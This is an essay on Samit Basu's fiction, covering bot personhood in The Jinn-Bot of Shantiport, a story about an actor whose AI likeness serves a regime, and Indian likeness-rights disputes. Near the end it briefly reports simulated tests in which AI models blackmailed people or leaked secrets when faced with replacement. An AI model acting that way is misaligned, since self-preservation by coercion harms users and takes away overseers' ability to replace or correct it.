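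Brett finds the debate timely because people disagree about slow and radical change while depending more and more on AI and other technologies. The novel continues after the seizure of power. A Goodreads reviewer divided the plot into getting power and then fixing things. For the second half, he asked whether the winners should root out their old enemies and risk becoming tyrants, or forgive them and risk their own downfall. He thought the book gave its answers without any assurance that they were right. Another reader took away only that revolutions are messy and the powerful stay in power, while one on NetGalley finished the book hopeful.

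Basu talked with Shaun Duke and Daniel Haeusser about the book's point of view and the difficulty of writing about revolutionary change in *756. Samit Basu (a.k.a. The Palimpsest)* (2023), an episode of the Skiffy and Fanty podcast. He had left a heroic victory over the system out of *Chosen Spirits*. In *The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport*, he gives his heroes a machine that could deliver one, then has them quarrel over how to use it.

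He told Marino that politics, not art, would win the key victories against inequality. This resembles Zohra's position, but he was talking about what novels can do, so it doesn't show that he sides with her against her daughter.

### Bots as people

Brett places the novel in a tradition going back to the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers rise up against their makers, introduced the word "robot". For Brett, the novel is about the right of every sentient creature to assert its own identity. He compares it with Martha Wells's Murderbot stories, about a security robot that has gained its freedom, because in both the machines mature emotionally without needing humans as a model.

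Bador's politics confirm this. Moku explains that he dreams of a world where bots "aren't just treated as people by humans who are nice" but are equal by law. He knows this is impossible for now and is willing to wait, and to fight in the meantime. Neither Bador nor Moku can see why Lina's impossible dream should come before Bador's. Other bots have already organised. A Goodreads reviewer was delighted to learn that the city's sex bots had disappeared because they had unionised.

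Bador's family is harder to judge. Lina and Zohra love him, but they keep secrets from him because the Tiger Clan could capture him and read his thoughts. Brett compares this to the conditional support white people give underrepresented groups. The comparison is only partly fair, since the danger is real and their caution doesn't depend on thinking less of him. Lina is also secretive by habit, and Bador himself shuts Moku out of his mind. Still, Bador runs the risks without knowing why, and nobody seems to have asked whether he would accept them.

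His love for his family raises another problem. When he introduces Lina to Moku, he jokes that she is a pain but he is "programmed to love her". If the joke is also true, her parents built in the affection that keeps him in a city he longs to leave. A Salon Futura reviewer, quoted on Basu's page, wondered whether parents try to program their biological children as ruthlessly as they might program a bot. Lina, whose life was planned before her birth, is the obvious example. Brett concentrates on the bots and makes less of this, but his argument extends to Lina, who also has to find out which of her ambitions are her own.

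Late in the book, Bador confides to Tanai, a visiting space hero, that he worries about being unnatural. Tanai replies that Bador exists and deserves to belong. Brett admires the speech for its respect for all people, artificial or not. The speech is moving, but Bador has said that kind words from nice humans are not enough.

### An overcrowded book

The plot also includes a royal engagement, hidden vaults, a romance with a man known as the Not-Prince, and a fight that Bador joins between a giant robot and a monster made of garbage. Murad admired the book's energy but thought there was "a leaner novel in here", or else a very good television series. She found that it tended to explain too much, with whole debates included and banter paced like a superhero film. One Goodreads reviewer compared the book to a tiny car full of clowns. Another loved Tanai but thought he could be cut without anyone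 missing him.

The novelist K. J. Charles, who read an advance copy, praised the book for being at once a romp, a serious novel about oligarchy and colonialism, a satire of familiar genre tropes and a love story, though she admitted that she couldn't say how the combination worked. Bhatia (2024), in *Interstellar Story*, explained the mixture by arguing that the best South Asian speculative fiction has always been a mash-up because it reflects its writers' hybrid selves.

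That is a good defence of retelling Aladdin with robots and Bengali puns, but a weaker defence of the long speeches and surplus subplots. Murad, who knows such cities at first hand, still wanted fewer of both. Still, 55% of the book's roughly 1,800 Goodreads ratings were four or five stars, and only 14% were one or two.

Charles was not alone in calling the novel satire, but Basu told Palat that it "wasn't particularly satire". He added that writers ruin the effect when they call their own work satirical, just as they lose readers immediately when they announce that a book is funny. That belief would give him a reason to avoid the word even if it fitted, which makes his description of the novel less convincing.

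## AI copies of film stars, and Basu's own comments on AI

Basu's short story *What Would Akanda Do?* returns to the near-future India of *Chosen Spirits* and follows a film star who has sold the rights to his face. It was published on 27 February 2026 in Future Tense Fiction, a series run by the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* and a centre at Arizona State University. The story is set in Mumbai instead of Delhi, but the rich still wear smartatts, the poor have implants in their necks, and aspiring Flowstars fill the parks. Chopra, the propagandist who offered Rudra a job in *Chosen Spirits*, may also return, as one character has the same name and much the same business.

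### How Avi Desai sold his face

Avi Desai signed the contract when his career was failing. He had lost two big franchises to the children of Telugu film stars, his last two films had flopped, and producers were starting to offer him father roles. A salesman, whose name he half remembers as Nick, told him that his generation of actors would be the first and last to become immortal. Nick said that within a couple of years companies would switch to invented digital performers, because audiences would watch anything shiny. Most of the top places were already taken.

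Nick's forecast gives Avi a reason to hurry. Avi doesn't notice that it also undermines the promise of lasting stardom, since audiences who will watch anything shiny don't need him in particular. In the demonstration he sees two avatars, a muscular young action hero and a sensitive dramatic lead with a subtler face than his own. He has never thought himself a great actor, and to him this looks like a lottery win.

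Years later his copies appear in films, games, advertisements and public-service messages, and he has no idea how many characters have his face. He has stopped using the internet because his feed kept showing him fake pornography of himself. He learns about his hits mostly from Bharat and Kuhu, the children of his ex-girlfriend's former driver, who meet him in the park every Tuesday with pirated merchandise for him to sign. He wonders whether they ever ask themselves why he looks so much older in person.

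The children's favourite is Akanda, a superhero who defends "Greater Indian Values". The first version was meant to spread a positive image of India around the world, and Avi thought seeing it was the best moment of his career. Akanda has since become a killer who uses saffron beams from his eyes to burn "anti-nationals", a common Indian insult for people accused of disloyalty. Saffron is the colour of Hindu nationalism. Avi had approved of the first version, but nobody had to ask him about the change.

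### The chief minister's friend

The government is about to demolish the children's neighbourhood. The police say the family are illegal Bangladeshis, dismiss their papers as fake and demand a bribe. Kuhu asks Avi to speak to the chief minister, the head of the state government, who she thinks is his friend. She has seen a video in which Avi praises the minister for filling Mumbai with big towers under a scheme called Operation Diamond Mumbai. Avi has never heard of the scheme and met the minister once, years ago, at a police function.

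The children believe the endorsement because they believe in all his roles. They have watched him protest against the British in a film about independence, so they ask him to join a protest against the demolitions. He refuses and warns them not to go. They go anyway, the police attack the crowd, and the children disappear.

Avi's manager, Anya, then refuses to let him use his connections while she is negotiating several large deals. His ex-girlfriend Mia, a documentary maker now in exile, calls him a "regime digital sock puppet" but sends him to Anil, who once ran errands on his film sets and whom Avi has forgotten. Avi offers the resistance his money, fame and influence. Anil pretends there is no resistance and accepts only the money, telling him, "Everything you had that meant something, you have already sold, sir."

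That night, drunk, Avi tries to speak for himself. He can't log in to his official accounts because he doesn't control them, so his assistant opens new ones and films him offering a reward for the children. The video disappears within a minute, and he gets a copyright warning. The chief minister's office threatens to sue him for piracy. By morning, two entertainment Flows have reported that anti-nationals made a deepfake of Avi criticising the minister and the police, and that the real Avi could never do such a thing.

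Avi's recording of himself is taken down as a pirated copy because other people own the rights to his image. The news reports rely instead on how his character compares with that of the copies, which have been loyal to the government for years and make the real Avi seem badly faked.

Once people know that convincing deepfakes exist, liars can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Usually the person in the recording makes the denial. Avi's case is stranger, because other people call his video fake on his behalf and he cannot contradict them.

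Enforcement also depends on who complains. When a Flowstar in Bhopal faked an affair with Avi, his manager destroyed her career. Nobody can do anything about the pornography, which embarrasses Avi but doesn't threaten a franchise, while his appeal for two missing children lasts about a minute.

### "Power needs a body"

The next morning Chopra calls and tells Avi, "I own part of you." The chief minister wants Avi's career ended, but Chopra has found from the data that Avi's copy is more popular than the minister in the minister's own campaign, so he would rather promote Avi than ruin him. He also says that the children are dead and that, officially, there was no protest.

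While Chopra is talking, Anil sends a message to Avi's private phone, posing as a bank, to say that two missing funds have been located. This means the children are alive, and Avi smiles. Chopra mistakes the smile for ambition and congratulates him on being able to act after all, unaware of what Avi is really hiding.

Avi asks why anyone needs his agreement, since Chopra already owns his image and can make him into anything. Chopra replies that fame only needs presentation, but "power needs a body".

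His only explanation is that politics takes actual work. A copy can endorse a chief minister, but somebody still has to hold the office and make deals with other officeholders. A real person is also useful to Chopra because he can threaten them with violence. Minutes earlier he warned Avi that some very bad men would break down his door if he didn't listen, a threat that would be pointless against an avatar. The disadvantage for Chopra is that a man can keep secrets from his owner, as Avi has just started to do.

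By the end, Avi has told Anya that he will run for chief minister and perhaps go further. He repeats to her that the children are dead, though he knows they aren't. When Anil's people ring, posing as bank fraudsters to collect his donation, he asks to meet the branch manager and open an account. He seems to be offering to work for the resistance from the inside.

But he has also ordered a crowd of adoring fans for a run along the seafront, with bodyguards to protect him from them and Flows to film it all, and he expects the fans to wave back. In the first paragraph he was wishing that the guards in his lobby would still greet him. The coded phone call suggests that he is deceiving Chopra, but Chopra could easily have read him correctly too, as the hired crowd suggests.

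### Likeness rights in India

Indian film stars have been going to court over AI copies for several years. In September 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered a group of websites and sellers to stop using the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's name, image and voice without her permission, including in AI-generated material. India has no statute on likeness rights, so judges have based this protection on privacy, trademark and related law.

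An order of that kind might help Avi with the pornography, but it would do much less about Akanda, because Avi gave his permission and took the money. His best argument would be that selling his image for entertainment didn't include campaigning for a politician. That would depend on the wording of the contract, which Basu never gives. The copyright warning is weaker, since copyright protects works such as films and photographs, not a person's face. But a platform can remove a video in a minute without deciding whether the copyright claim is valid, and by the time a court had ruled on it, the appeal would have been useless.

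A dispute over the film *Raanjhanaa* comes closer to Avi's situation. In August 2025 the film's owner, Eros International, re-released the Tamil version of the 2013 romance with a new ending, made with AI, in which the hero survives. Dhanush, who played the hero, said the change had stripped the film of its soul and the company had gone ahead despite his clear objection. Eros owned only the film, not the actor, but the new ending still showed him giving a performance he had never agreed to.

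The entertainment Flows' false report that Avi's video appeal is a deepfake also has a basis in fact. During the 2024 general election, fake videos circulated that showed the actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising the prime minister, Narendra Modi, and both men complained to the police. Viewers who remember a case like that have good reason to believe the report.

### Mumbai in January 2026

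*Issues in Science and Technology* published a response by Moira Shourie, *The Dividing Towers of Mumbai*, alongside the story. Shourie compares Basu's city with the Mumbai she visited that January, about thirty years after she moved there to work for MTV India. She concludes that Mumbai hasn't yet become the place in the story but is "well on its way".

Shourie starts her comparison at the airport, where passport control moved faster than any she had seen in New York or Los Angeles. Travellers who join DigiYatra, a scheme linked to their government identity number and biometrics, have their own lanes. Shourie sees the tattoos and implants in Basu's fiction as a futuristic version of these airport checks. An officer scanned her passport, took her aside and asked whether she had come as a media executive or a tourist. She read the question as a warning. Over the next few days, her friends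 told her that they often switch off their phones and leave them in another room when they meet.

The airport episode may have been routine. The friends' habit is better evidence, because it shows that people in Mumbai already behave as if someone were listening through their phones, whether or not anyone is.

Shourie finds the closest match to Operation Diamond Mumbai in the redevelopment of Dharavi, a slum of more than a million people on about a square mile of very valuable land. The Adani Group, a conglomerate, is leading the project and advertises over 100,000 homes for "eligible" residents. Some residents have resisted because they fear they will never be able to return, and one relocation site is a toxic dump that nobody has cleaned up. In the story, Kuhu's mother also fears exclusion and says the family won't be let into the new towers.

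Shourie imagines that Basu modelled Avi's housing complex on the Bandra-Kurla Complex, a business district on reclaimed marsh where the Ambanis, Asia's richest family, have built a lavish cultural centre. Avi's complex is similarly luxurious, but Basu puts it on top of the demolished mansions of film stars rather than on marshland. Shourie's comparison is strongest on housing and surveillance. She mentions the sale of Avi's likeness in her plot summary, but the Mumbai she describes has no counterpart to his avatars.

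### *The Pictures of Darpan Ray*

Avi's bargain, in which he ages while his pictures stay young, reverses the one in Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where a beautiful young man's portrait ages in his place. Basu's next book, *The Pictures of Darpan Ray*, retells Wilde's novel in a Bollywood setting. It was on sale by mid-November 2026, according to Basu's website. *Darpan* means "mirror" in Hindi and Bengali, and "Ray" is "Gray" without the first letter.

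Before publication, Basu told Palat that the book was partly a way of venting after years of watching the film industry up close and seeing parts of it decline. In her article, Palat lists its themes as eternal youth, vanity and the way a film star's public image never changes. Moving Wilde's story to Bollywood makes sense because a star's career ordinarily separates the person from the image, which takes a magic painting in Wilde's version.

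Despite the resemblance to Avi's story, nothing that Basu or his agents have published about the novel mentions AI. Basu and A Suitable Agency, which represents the book in the Indian subcontinent, both call it his first work of contemporary fiction. That makes invented technology less likely, though the novel could still feature the AI that film studios already use.

The label is for the Indian market. Basu told Palat that he was "switching genres" to approach the West, where the book is a "literary fantasy crossover". She describes the project as a double edition, with a different mode of storytelling for each market. *Chosen Spirits* was also rewritten for its American edition, but only after it had been published in India. With *Darpan Ray*, Basu was planning for both markets before the book was out, and making use of their different attitudes to genre.

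*The Indian Express* called the novel "a caustic, propulsive critique of a culture obsessed with perpetual youth and hollow spectacle". Basu quotes the line on his website, where he would be unlikely to include any reservations the reviewer had. Still, it suggests that the venting got into the book.

### What Basu says about AI

Basu's most direct comments on AI are in one paragraph of "MisAnthropic", an issue of his newsletter, *Duck of Dystopia*. The title is a pun on Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He must have written the issue in summer 2025, because it mentions a court ruling from 23 June and comes before an August issue in Reletter's chronological list.

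The paragraph is a comic list of bad news. Basu writes that experienced doomscrollers learn to sort their reading by type of apocalypse, and that AI is currently the least depressing type. He then summarises five news stories about AI, leaving some detail out of most of them for the sake of the joke.

Basu is wrong to say that Anthropic won a case in which the judge decided its piracy was fine. Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on the authors' books was fair use, meaning that American copyright law allowed it without their permission. But he also ruled that fair use did not cover keeping a permanent library of pirated books, and he sent that part of the case towards trial. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

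Basu next mentions a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom he calls "Claude's dad". In Basu's version, half of white-collar jobs will go. Amodei had told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which is still alarming but covers fewer jobs and is less certain.

Basu also cites MIT research on the "cognitive cost" of using chatbots, and calls this cost a loss of intelligence. The researchers had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting what they had just written. This suggests that people put less effort into an essay when a machine helps them write it, but the experiment didn't measure whether the participants became less intelligent.

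The other two stories concern Meta and Anthropic. Meta was offering enormous sums that summer to recruit a team to build superintelligence. Basu compares the team to the Avengers and expects the effort to end in another embarrassing memoir about the company. He then says that AIs have learned to blackmail users and sabotage companies, and jokes that this should go really well. He doesn't mention that the report behind the joke described simulated tests with fictional victims. In these tests, AI models working for invented companies sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals.

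Basu makes one argument among the jokes, which is that people in the arts and media have been "screaming about" AI for years, and the rest of society may start to care only when office jobs are at risk. He then jokes that, because of chatbots, the rest of society may not understand the problem. The complaint still seems serious, and it is the closest he comes to a position on AI and creative work.

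"What Would Akanda Do?" doesn't make the same complaint. Avi is an artist who raised no alarm and thought he was getting a good deal. The story's harsh remarks about AI come from its characters. Avi, for instance, finds Akanda's lines so bad that he thinks a machine probably wrote them. When Basu announced the story in his newsletter, he said only that it was about a star who had signed away his likeness to AI and "now has some thoughts".

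Basu's other comments on AI add little. In 2020 he mentioned trackers with AI assistants, but his point was about surveillance. The description of *Adapting to Change*, his Say Again podcast interview with Amrita Tripathi, lists the growing role of AI among the industry changes he has had to adapt to.

Basu has made no public rule about using AI to write, even for his own students. *Workshops/teaching* sets out the fees, feedback and application requirements for the novel-writing course he planned to run from September 2026, but doesn't mention AI. He tells students there that there is no one true way to write a novel, and that writers only improve by working out what suits them. He has given that sort of advice for years, so it is probably not a comment on whether they should use chatbots.
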